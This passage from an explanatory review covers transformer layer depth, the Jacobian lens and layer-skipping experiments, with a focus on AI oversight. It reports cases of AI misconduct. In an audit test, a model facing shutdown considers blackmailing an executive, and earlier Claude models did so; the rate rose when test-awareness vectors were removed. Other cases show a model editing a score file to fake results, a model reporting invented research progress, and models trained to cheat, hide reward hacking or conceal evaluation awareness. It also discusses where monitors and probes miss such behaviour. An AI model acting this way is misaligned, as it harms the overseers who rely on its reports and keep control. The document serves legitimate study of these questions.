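| About 38% to 60% | Unspoken concepts | Mostly noise | Forecast of the output |
| About 60% to 92% | Unspoken concepts | Increasingly the same concepts | Forecast of the output |
| Above about 92% | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In a 60-layer model, the middle band would run from about layer 23 to layer 55.

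The researchers placed the boundaries where several statistics change together. At around 38% of the network's depth, the readouts become sharply peaked on a few tokens, and the top token starts to persist from one position to the next. The lens vectors also spread out from a small subspace to most of the stream. At around 92%, persistence drops and agreement with the next token jumps. The researchers call their placement of the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc". They also sampled only 25 layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

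These statistics all come from the lens, so the early layers might hold concepts that it can't read. One experiment therefore did without the lens. Researchers fed the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions and measured how close the stream was to the one each country produces alone. In early layers the stream followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% depth onward it was close to one country or the other. Most of this shift happened between 21% and 42%, so something does change in this region, though more gradually than a single boundary suggests.

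The bands may not carry over to other models. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that open models run with Anthropic's released code show no clear division into three bands. Nanda and two collaborators reproduced some of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. This suggests that the lens works on models other than Claude, but it doesn't establish where the bands lie.

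Even within the middle band, a single layer shows only part of the content. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of those it had already read appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens somewhere in the band. At 79% depth alone, only one or two did.

A concept can also play different roles at different depths. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, then asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's lens vector between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to name the concept it was supposed to avoid. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% of the depth made the model less likely to name the concept in both tasks.

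### Readings from safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in this scenario but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

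To find out whether recognizing the test affected this good behaviour, the researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens, such as "fake" and "fictional", throughout the middle band. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0 of 180.

Nanda suspects that this result is confounded. The intervention may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and leaving out a sentence about being tested can change everything the model writes afterward, regardless of what it had recognized. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, about four of those runs would have involved blackmail. Their absence is some evidence against the simpler explanation,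 although those runs may have differed in other ways.

Other readings came from audits of newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a test of Opus 4.5, an auditor returned fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and reported invented research progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" inside the fabricated results, so the model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection. Nanda found this case especially impressive because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation on a first reading.

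The researchers also tested the Jacobian lens on two models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" near the start of its responses, but almost never showed them for a comparison model. The other had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions such as simple multiplication, while the logit lens showed neither. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for, whereas an overseer of an unfamiliar model would have to work out which of thousands of possible words matter.

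### Missing words and automatic processing

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can represent only single-token concepts. In the email test, "blackmail" appeared as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the residual stream just before each word would appear. It recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the original lens did much worse on longer ones. But the variant sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

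The concepts the Jacobian lens can identify depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda's group found tokens for "what does it mean" in the lens output on ambiguous sentences. A list of words also doesn't show how concepts relate. If "user" and "deceive" appear together, the model may be planning to deceive the user or suspect the user of deceiving someone.

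Some processing doesn't depend on what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept's presence in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

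A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. Someone using the lens to look for the count would therefore have missed it during ordinary writing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had made that behaviour automatic.

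### Tests of the lens as a detector

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to produce false positives, probably many when people use it to look for hidden deception. He thinks it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Their score is the average log-probability the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. On transcripts of Opus 4.6, they compared the score with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences. The score separated the positions flagged by the autoencoder from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. This measures agreement between two interpretability tools, both of which could be wrong.

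Flags were also rare, at about 0.2% of positions. Even if the detector caught every flagged position, a 5% false-positive rate would produce more than 20 false alarms for each correct detection. Of the 16 evaluations the researchers scored, 6 scored no higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, ran a test with a separate label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, while keeping such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Then they tried to predict the sign from the stream just before the reasoning began, with detectors built on the original model. One was an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the AUROCs:

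| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's readout | Lens, best readout | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The best lens readout has the highest median, but it is the best of 22 the researchers tried. Anthropic's own readout did little better than chance. On BBH, checking whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" gave an AUROC of 0.973, better than any detector in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the best lens readout, 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle.

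The low scores don't rule out using the lens to detect staged scenarios like the blackmail test, because the trained model mostly responded to cues that a prompt was an exam question. It added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues also averaged the lens over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from Sonnet 4.5's middle band. If Hoel is right about open models, that range may not suit Qwen.

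### Choosing a layer to read

The best layers for reading unspoken concepts differ from the best layers for reading the next token. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it does worse than even the logit lens. An overseer who chose a layer by its accuracy at that task would end up in the last few layers, where the next token has replaced the unspoken concepts. Comparing readouts with labelled examples of the concepts would be a better way to choose.

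The midpoint of the stack falls inside the middle band but may still be too early. In Opus 4.5, for example, the first result in a multi-step calculation reached the top of the lens only at about 71% depth, which would be around layer 43 in a 60-layer model.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on a single layer, at the same 71% depth, as a tool for an automated auditing agent. The agent had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing internally in six transcripts. The claims came from the findings of a natural-language autoencoder, which also helped to set the correct answers. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder. On a transcript about gaming a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder, and on one where the model unexpectedly switched to Russian, it scored 6.0 and 9.9. Both tools read the same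 layer, so the choice of layer alone can't explain the gap. Some of the missing information was probably in that layer in a form that single words couldn't express.

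## What each layer adds and what happens when it is skipped

The lenses translate what the stream holds at a given layer, but they don't show how much that layer added or what would change without it. Csordás and colleagues measured both, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that interfering with a model's layers harms maths performance most.

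### The size of a contribution

The simplest measurement compares the length of a layer's output with the length of the stream it enters:

```
relative contribution of a layer = length of (a + m) / length of h
```

A value of 0.1 means the layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average value stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for the attention sublayers. It rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed a similar drop.

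Some of the decline in each layer's relative contribution comes simply from adding its output to a growing stream. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. After n layers the stream has length √n, so the next layer's relative contribution is 1/√n. That is 0.32 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.12 after 70. Larger weights in later layers could offset this, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the growth of the stream is the main reason deep layers have so little influence. In this idealized case, though, the relative contribution shrinks by only about 1% per layer around layer 40, so growth of this kind can't produce a sudden drop there.

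The drop is also less clear in other models. The contributions of later layers fall less in the Qwen 3 family, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

### Erasing, writing and strengthening

The second measurement is the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream it enters, which depends on direction and not on length:

```
cosine similarity = (a + m) · h / (length of (a + m) × length of h)
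```

Csordás and colleagues measure the similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream. They read a negative value as erasing features, a value near zero as writing new ones, and a positive value as strengthening existing ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's value was near zero, which they attribute to the model gathering context from neighbouring tokens. The next layers were mostly positive, and the rest of the first half was mostly negative. The similarity turned positive around the middle, where the contributions shrink. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports much the same sequence in Qwen 2.5. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B-Base the outer layers tend to reinforce the stream, while the middle layers oppose it or write at right angles to it.

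Csordás and colleagues caution that features probably overlap in the stream, so the simple interpretation of the signs may not hold in practice. They also note that the measure misses new features when a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening old ones. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine similarity between the two is −0.32, so the layer counts as erasing even though most of what it adds is new.

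A positive value is also hard to interpret. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so a layer that made the whole stream 10% longer would leave the next layer's input practically unchanged. Strengthening features has an effect only if some gain more than others, and the cosine similarity doesn't show which ones do.

Comparing the streams at adjacent layers is even less informative. Their similarity is often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 70B, but the streams after 40 and 41 layers would also have a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the idealized case above, where each layer adds something entirely new. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) used a different similarity measure to calculate how similar layers would be from accumulation alone, and compared this with sixteen models. In fifteen of them, the layers were more alike than accumulation would make them, largely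 because the outputs of different layers were correlated. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, showed the same pattern once they corrected for the very long stream vector at the first token of each text. They warn against treating this pattern as proof that a model leaves its depth unused.

### Skipping a layer

To test whether later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues ran each problem through the model and saved the stream at every layer. They then ran it again with one layer, s, switched off, so that layer s + 1 received the same stream that had entered layer s. The layers above ran as usual on the altered stream. For each later layer l, they calculated:

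```
relative change at layer l =
    length of (normal contribution of l − contribution of l with s skipped)
    / length of (normal contribution of l)
```

If layer l normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when layer s is skipped, the relative change is 0.2. A value of zero means layer l adds the same vector with or without layer s. The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because the model might use some late layers only when a problem requires deep computation. To measure the effect on the output, they subtracted one run's vector of token probabilities from the other's and took the length of the difference.

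Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers contributed, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones to the model's output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work.

The earlier example of a logit that rises in twelve steps of 0.5 shows how both results can hold. If the steps are independent and we skip layer 45, layers 50, 55 and 60 still add 0.5 each, so their relative change is zero. But the final logit is 0.5 lower, and the token's probability falls from 80% to 71%.

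Another version of the experiment removed a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the effects spread. It revealed scattered pairs of strongly linked layers, some with many layers between them. So the late layers are not completely independent, and a few links may be enough for serial composition.

McGrath and colleagues also found that layers are loosely coupled, in that disabling an attention layer usually affected only a few of the layers above it. Late MLPs in their experiments tended to lower the leading token's score, so refinement can make a model less confident in its answer.

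Skipping a layer may understate its importance, because removing a component can shrink the stream, and the final normalization then scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling alone makes up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on the output. Skipping may also overstate a layer's importance if the layers above receive a stream unlike any in normal use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each removal as a dose whose strength varies between inputs, and finds that some doses push activations outside their usual range. This could cause part of the disruption from skipping an early layer.

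### The current token and later tokens

The first skipping experiment combines a layer's effect on the current token with its effect on later tokens. To isolate the effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. The text was the same in both runs, so the skipped layer could affect later tokens only through attention. At every layer, attention reads two cached vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, which the model computes from that token's stream.

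In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a second-half layer barely changed any layer's work at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Its effect on later predictions was also much smaller than that of a first-half layer:

| Skipped layer | Work of later layers | Output, including the current token | Predictions at later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Large change | Large change | Large change |
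| In the second half | Small change | Large change | Small change |

In the chat version of the model, all layers mattered somewhat more for later predictions, but the two halves still differed greatly. The conference version of Csordás and colleagues' paper extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to seven families of protein models. In nearly all of them, late layers had little effect on other positions, although in ESM3 the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

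The architecture causes some of the decline. The last layer's output goes straight to the unembedding, so no later token can attend to it. The output of the layer below can reach later tokens only through the last layer's attention. But a layer at the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B has 40 layers above it that could carry its output to later tokens, so this limit doesn't explain why the effect drops so early.

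Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested the same idea by altering the streams of every token except the current one. In one test, they froze the earlier tokens' streams at a certain layer, so that all higher layers received the same copy. In another, they replaced the streams with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capital cities, the models they tried did about as well as usual with the top half of layers frozen, or with random vectors in roughly the top 30%. When they replaced the stream at the word "Italy" with the one for "France", the models answered "Paris" if the swap came early in the stack, but "Rome" if it came in the top third.

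In arithmetic, freezing the top half was again harmless, but random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers. Switching off attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. The late layers still had to fetch numbers from earlier tokens, but the midpoint version of those numbers was good enough. On a reading-comprehension test, however, Mistral 7B matched its normal score only when the freeze began around layer 30 of 32.

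Late layers may do little for later tokens because most of what carries over is a by-product of the current prediction. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a model computes features specifically for later tokens, from "breadcrumbs", in which features useful now also help later. It found mostly breadcrumbs in GPT-2, but more pre-caching in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found further evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. Final adjustments to the next word's probabilities would be of little use at the following token, where the model has a different word to predict.

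Two experiments on numbers show that late layers can nevertheless pass information to later tokens. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), just before the model wrote a number, researchers replaced its stream at layer 43 with the stream for another number that had the same first digit. They then supplied that digit as the next token and let the model continue. The probability of the other number's last digit rose to 0.737, compared with 0.020 in a control that used an unrelated number. The cached keys and values up to layer 43 hadn't changed, so the next token must have received information about the other number from the layers above.

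In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit to a late MLP left the first digit of a number unchanged but shifted the model's preference for the second digit. The edit affected the second digit through the cached keys and values of layers 30 to 35. The shift was small, and on a held-out prompt the model still wrote 17.

These experiments are consistent with the skipping results, because inserting a whole stream replaces everything the layers below have computed, while skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds. If several late layers each make the same number available to later tokens, skipping any one of them changes little.

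### Where the lens curves turn

Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final prediction, and how many of their top five tokens matched. The divergence began to fall and the overlap began to rise around the middle of the network, near the layer where the contributions shrink, the cosine similarity turns positive and the effect on later tokens fades. They take this agreement as evidence that the second half mainly refines the output.

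But representational drift can make the logit lens unreliable. The curves would turn at the same place if the model had formed its prediction earlier and only converted it there into a form the lens can read. This makes them weaker evidence than the skipping experiments.

The measures also diverge in other models. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, repeated them on models working as agents, which use tools over several turns. These are the relative depths for coding tasks:

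| Model | Cosine similarity turns positive for good | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 42% | 92% | 94% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74% | 70% | 85% |

In the Qwen model, the cosine similarity and the lens measures mark points half the network apart. The choice of thresholds accounts for some of this gap, since a curve may begin to fall long before it reaches half its maximum. Even so, an overseer can't use the point marked by one measure to locate the points marked by the others.

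### Reading at the midpoint

If the late layers do important but mostly independent work, an overseer at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B has access to most of the conclusions that the model will reuse at later tokens, but not to the final choice among possible outputs. Gupta and colleagues found this division when they applied the tuned lens to multiple-choice tasks. The valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and their order kept changing afterward. When Pythia 6.9B judged film reviews, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer, whichever answer the model finally gave.

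Suppose a user asks a model whether it deleted a file, and it did. Halfway through the network, the residual stream may already encode the deletion while "yes" and "no" are both still leading candidates for the answer. A probe for the deletion could work at this layer, but a probe for the lie might detect nothing because the model has not yet selected "no". Once the model writes its answer, the overseer can compare it with the deletion probe's result. This helps less when the token triggers an irreversible action.

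The late layers can still influence everything that follows, because the model reads each token it has written. Csordás and colleagues excluded this route by keeping the text fixed. This route is also the easiest for an overseer to watch.

Probing the middle layer isn't reliable in every model. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers seem to process each token mostly without building on results from earlier tokens. The model starts to combine information from earlier tokens around layer 40, 62.5% of the way through, and a single layer moves most of it. A probe at the midpoint, layer 32, would be too early to detect any conclusion that depends on combining those results.

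### Ten problems and a maximum

Both skipping results rely on the largest effect over all tokens and problems, which supports the result for later tokens better than the one for the current token. If the largest effect on later tokens is small, every other effect in the sample is small too. For the current token, the maximum could exaggerate how much late layers matter, because a layer that changed one token in a thousand and did nothing for the rest would still appear important.

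The output measure can also miss effects that matter to an overseer. It responds mainly to large shifts in probability, so it would barely change if the chance of a harmful token rose from 0.01% to 1%. Measuring on fixed text also misses errors that build up as a model writes. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that most layers seem dispensable when researchers only score the likelihood of given text, but that the middle and deeper layers are needed when the model must generate its answers.

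Ten problems are too few to rule out anything rare. If late layers passed a result to later tokens in 5% of problems, a random sample of ten would miss this about 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing a mechanism that operates in 1% of them. School maths problems are also unlikely to elicit deception, so a larger sample of them might still miss the computations an overseer cares about most.

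The depth needed also varies between tokens in a single text. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (2025) adds a small trained router to each layer of Llama 3 8B that sends each token through the layer or around it. Tokens used between 16 and 32 layers, so an average would hide the ones that need all 32.

Cui and Luo looked for such cases in longer tasks. In a coding task with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the middle and late layers had little effect on later tokens in the first turn, much as in Llama 3.1 70B. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 of the model's 48 had a much larger effect. Cui and Luo conclude that the model uses more of its depth as the task becomes more complex.

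The growing length of the text is another possible explanation. Cui and Luo also take the maximum over positions when they measure how much later layers depend on earlier ones, and each turn adds more positions. If one token in a thousand shows a strong effect, a text of 200 tokens has an 18% chance of containing one, and a text of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance. The maximum would rise even if the model processed every token as before. Comparing turns at equal length would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, an overseer of a long agent run can expect late layers to pass something on at some point, and one token where this happens may be enough to carry a plan forward.

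## What changes when a network has more layers

The skipping experiments compare layers within one model, so they don't show what a model gains from having 64 layers instead of 28. Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth strongly predicts benchmark performance, even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. If the extra layers do the same work in smaller steps, a monitor that works halfway through a shallow model should also work halfway through a deep one. But if they compute new things, the deep model may produce results that have no counterpart in the shallow one.

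### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. If the larger model performed the same computation as the smaller one in its first 28 layers and then added more, layer 14 would be similar in both models, and the larger model's last 20 layers would be hard to predict from the smaller model. If it spread the same computation over more layers, the smaller model's layer 14 would best match the larger model's layer 24, because both are halfway through their networks.

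For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's:

```
relative error = length of (h in 14B − h predicted from 1.5B) / length of h in 14B
```

Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely to spread the smaller one's computation over more layers than to do something entirely new. They chose models that share a tokenizer but were trained independently, since a model trained to imitate another might also copy its arrangement of layers. Training the maps between the models' layers took 80 days of processor time, and they tested only this one pair.

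The maps are better at showing what two models share than at ruling out new computation. Suppose conclusions found only in the larger model make up 5% of the squared length of its stream. A map that missed all of them but got everything else right would have a relative error of only 0.22, and the pattern of matching layers would still appear. A share that small can matter, because the active lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained less than 10% of the variance and still had a large effect on what the model could report.

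### Where refinement begins

Effective depth is the layer at which a chosen measure says that a model passes from building features to refining its output. Hu, Zhou and Zhang, in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, calculated it for Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the three thresholds that Cui and Luo later applied to agents. These are the results on GSM8K. The layer numbers start from zero, so layer 46 is the 47th:

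| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity turns positive | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, chat version | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B, chat version | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B, chat version | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B, chat version | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |
| 32B, base version | 64 | 46 (73%) | 57 (91%) | 59 (94%) |

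The length of the refining stage depends more on the choice of measure than on the choice of model. In the 32B base model, the stage has 17 layers after the turning point by the first measure, 6 by the second and 4 by the third.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that effective depth stays at a stable fraction of total depth as models grow. The cosine measure supports this for the chat models, but the fraction varies more among the base models, at 61% in the 1.5B model and 43%, 65% and 73% in the three larger ones. Only the two smallest base models are versions specialized for maths, so differences in training may explain some of the spread.

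The lens measures seem to rise slightly with model size, as the paper notes. In the chat models, though, the rise comes between 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28 layers, so extra depth can't have caused it. The 32B model has more than twice as many layers as the 7B model, but both lens measures are within a percentage point of their 7B values. The table therefore fits a stable fraction fairly well, but it covers only three depths in one model family.

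Some individual values are clearly wrong. For a 1.5B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the KL measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two datasets. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, especially those based on the logit lens. Representational drift also affects the logit-lens measures, so they may place the start of refinement too late.

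Training a model to write long chains of reasoning didn't increase its effective depth. The 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had its turning points at layers 42, 55 and 58, slightly earlier than the base model's on every measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang attribute such models' better reasoning to the longer text the models write. An overseer can read that text but would not see deeper computation within a forward pass.

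Gahtan and colleagues used a different measure, an effective depth calculated from how similar the streams at different layers are. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and between 32 and 64 layers had an effective depth of 1.15 to 2.30 layers. The researchers point out that because the stream accumulates, the ratio of effective to actual depth is small however many layers a model has, so the figure isn't direct evidence of wasted layers.

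### Smaller steps

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which extra layers could improve a model. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those below it, which is a form of serial composition. In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and more layers follow it more closely, which is close to gradual refinement. In ensemble averaging, many layers estimate the same thing with different errors, and this redundancy improves the prediction because the errors partly cancel when the stream adds the estimates up.

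Liu and colleagues tested which of these fits real models by running about 2 million tokens of web text through the Pythia models and measuring how far each layer turns the residual stream. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between by roughly 26 degrees. This even pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

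In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers took smaller steps, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the depth from 24 to 48 layers would cut the average step from 26 degrees to 13. The growth of the residual stream can't explain all of this. In an idealized case where every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, doubling the depth would divide the average step by only about 1.4, to 18 degrees.

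The even steps are evidence against compositional assembly, which predicts that simple inputs would stop changing in early layers while harder ones kept changing. To distinguish the other two explanations, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the outputs of neighbouring layers. Along a smooth path, each step should point in nearly the same direction as the next. Neighbouring steps were only weakly correlated, which fits ensemble averaging better. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, though the pattern was less clear in OPT.

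### What doubling the depth does to the loss

Liu and colleagues also split a model's loss into separate terms for its width m, its number of layers ℓ and its number of training tokens D:

```
loss = c_m / m^α_m  +  c_ℓ / ℓ^α_ℓ  +  c_D / D^α_D  +  L₀
```

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The fit uses 203 data points reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, leaving out the 40 with the highest loss. It gives a depth exponent α_ℓ of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a width exponent α_m of 0.98 ± 0.08.

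With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the number of layers multiplies the depth term by 2^−1.2, or 0.44. Varying the exponent by one standard error either way gives a range of 0.35 to 0.54. The other terms stay the same, so the total loss falls by much less than half, and each further doubling reduces it by less than half as much as the one before.

The two assembly regimes that fit the small steps imply different exponents. If each of 32 layers estimates the same quantity with an independent error of typical size 1, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 1/√32, or about 0.18. With 64 layers, this falls to 0.125. Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the depth halves the depth term and the exponent is 1.

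Suppose a network's ℓ layers follow a smooth curve in straight steps. Each step is about 1/ℓ long and misses the curve by about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they accumulate to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would then divide the depth term by eight, which is far from the fitted value.

Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning on small networks without attention. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to match the target probabilities produced by a 128-layer "teacher" network. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, so that the teacher's computation followed no smooth path, the students' exponent was close to 1. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, the exponent rose to 3, as the calculation predicts, but only if the target probabilities were spread over many outputs. For sharply peaked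 targets, it stayed near 1, apparently because the students had not finished learning.

This last case weakens the argument that language models must be averaging. Language models also learn many peaked distributions, and Chinchilla-style compute-optimal training stops well before the loss levels off. So an exponent near 1 could come from smooth refinement that training left incomplete. The weak correlation between neighbouring steps is better evidence for averaging than the exponent.

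The exponent is also less certain than the fit suggests. Wider Chinchilla models tend to be deeper, with depth growing roughly as the 0.67th power of width. Along that trend, the width term falls about as fast as depth to the power −1.5, which is hard to distinguish from a depth term that falls as depth to the power −1.2. The formula predicts held-out losses to within 0.4%, but this tests only the total loss, not how the formula divides it between width and depth.

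When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled versions of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is one-fifteenth of their standard error of 0.3, although both are meant to describe the uncertainty of the same fit. If the data barely constrain the exponent, the fitting procedure may stop near the same value each time, so the standard error of 0.3 is safer to use.

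### Groups of similar layers

Ensemble averaging would help an overseer if it described the whole network. Halfway through a 64-layer model, the residual stream would hold the average of 32 estimates, which would be as accurate as the final stream of a similar 32-layer model.

But Liu and colleagues leave room for serial composition between groups of layers. They give Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupt the words "The Space Needle", and then restore the residual stream at one place at a time to see where doing so recovers the answer, "Seattle". Two groups of layers stand out, an earlier one that retrieves memories associated with the Space Needle and a later one that uses them to extract the city. Making a model deeper would add layers to each group without necessarily adding a new group, which also explains why layers at the same relative depth match across models.

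In a deeper version of the model that plans to hard-code its test answers, the plan might still depend on a fact computed earlier, with both steps spread over more layers. If the plan forms at layer 38 of a 60-layer model, an overseer would look for it around layer 76 of a similar 120-layer model. A probe at the midpoint of either model would be too early to detect the plan.

### Why late layers add so little

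In pre-norm models, the residual stream grows with depth, which is one reason late layers change it proportionally less. Weight decay makes it harder for these layers to compensate with larger outputs, but doesn't prevent it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that the large outputs seen in practice come from the learned scaling factors in each layer's normalization.

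Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against pre-norm in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They report that nearly half of the layers in popular models are less effective than expected, and argue that the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models with 12 to 32 layers, trained with all other settings the same. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less useful on average, depended less on one another and were easier to swap.

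Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalized input to each layer by the square root of the layer's number:

```
next h = h + F( Norm(h) / √ℓ )
```

At layer 16 the input is a quarter of its usual size, and at layer 64 an eighth. Shrinking the inputs is meant to help late layers by keeping the stream from growing so fast that their additions become negligible.

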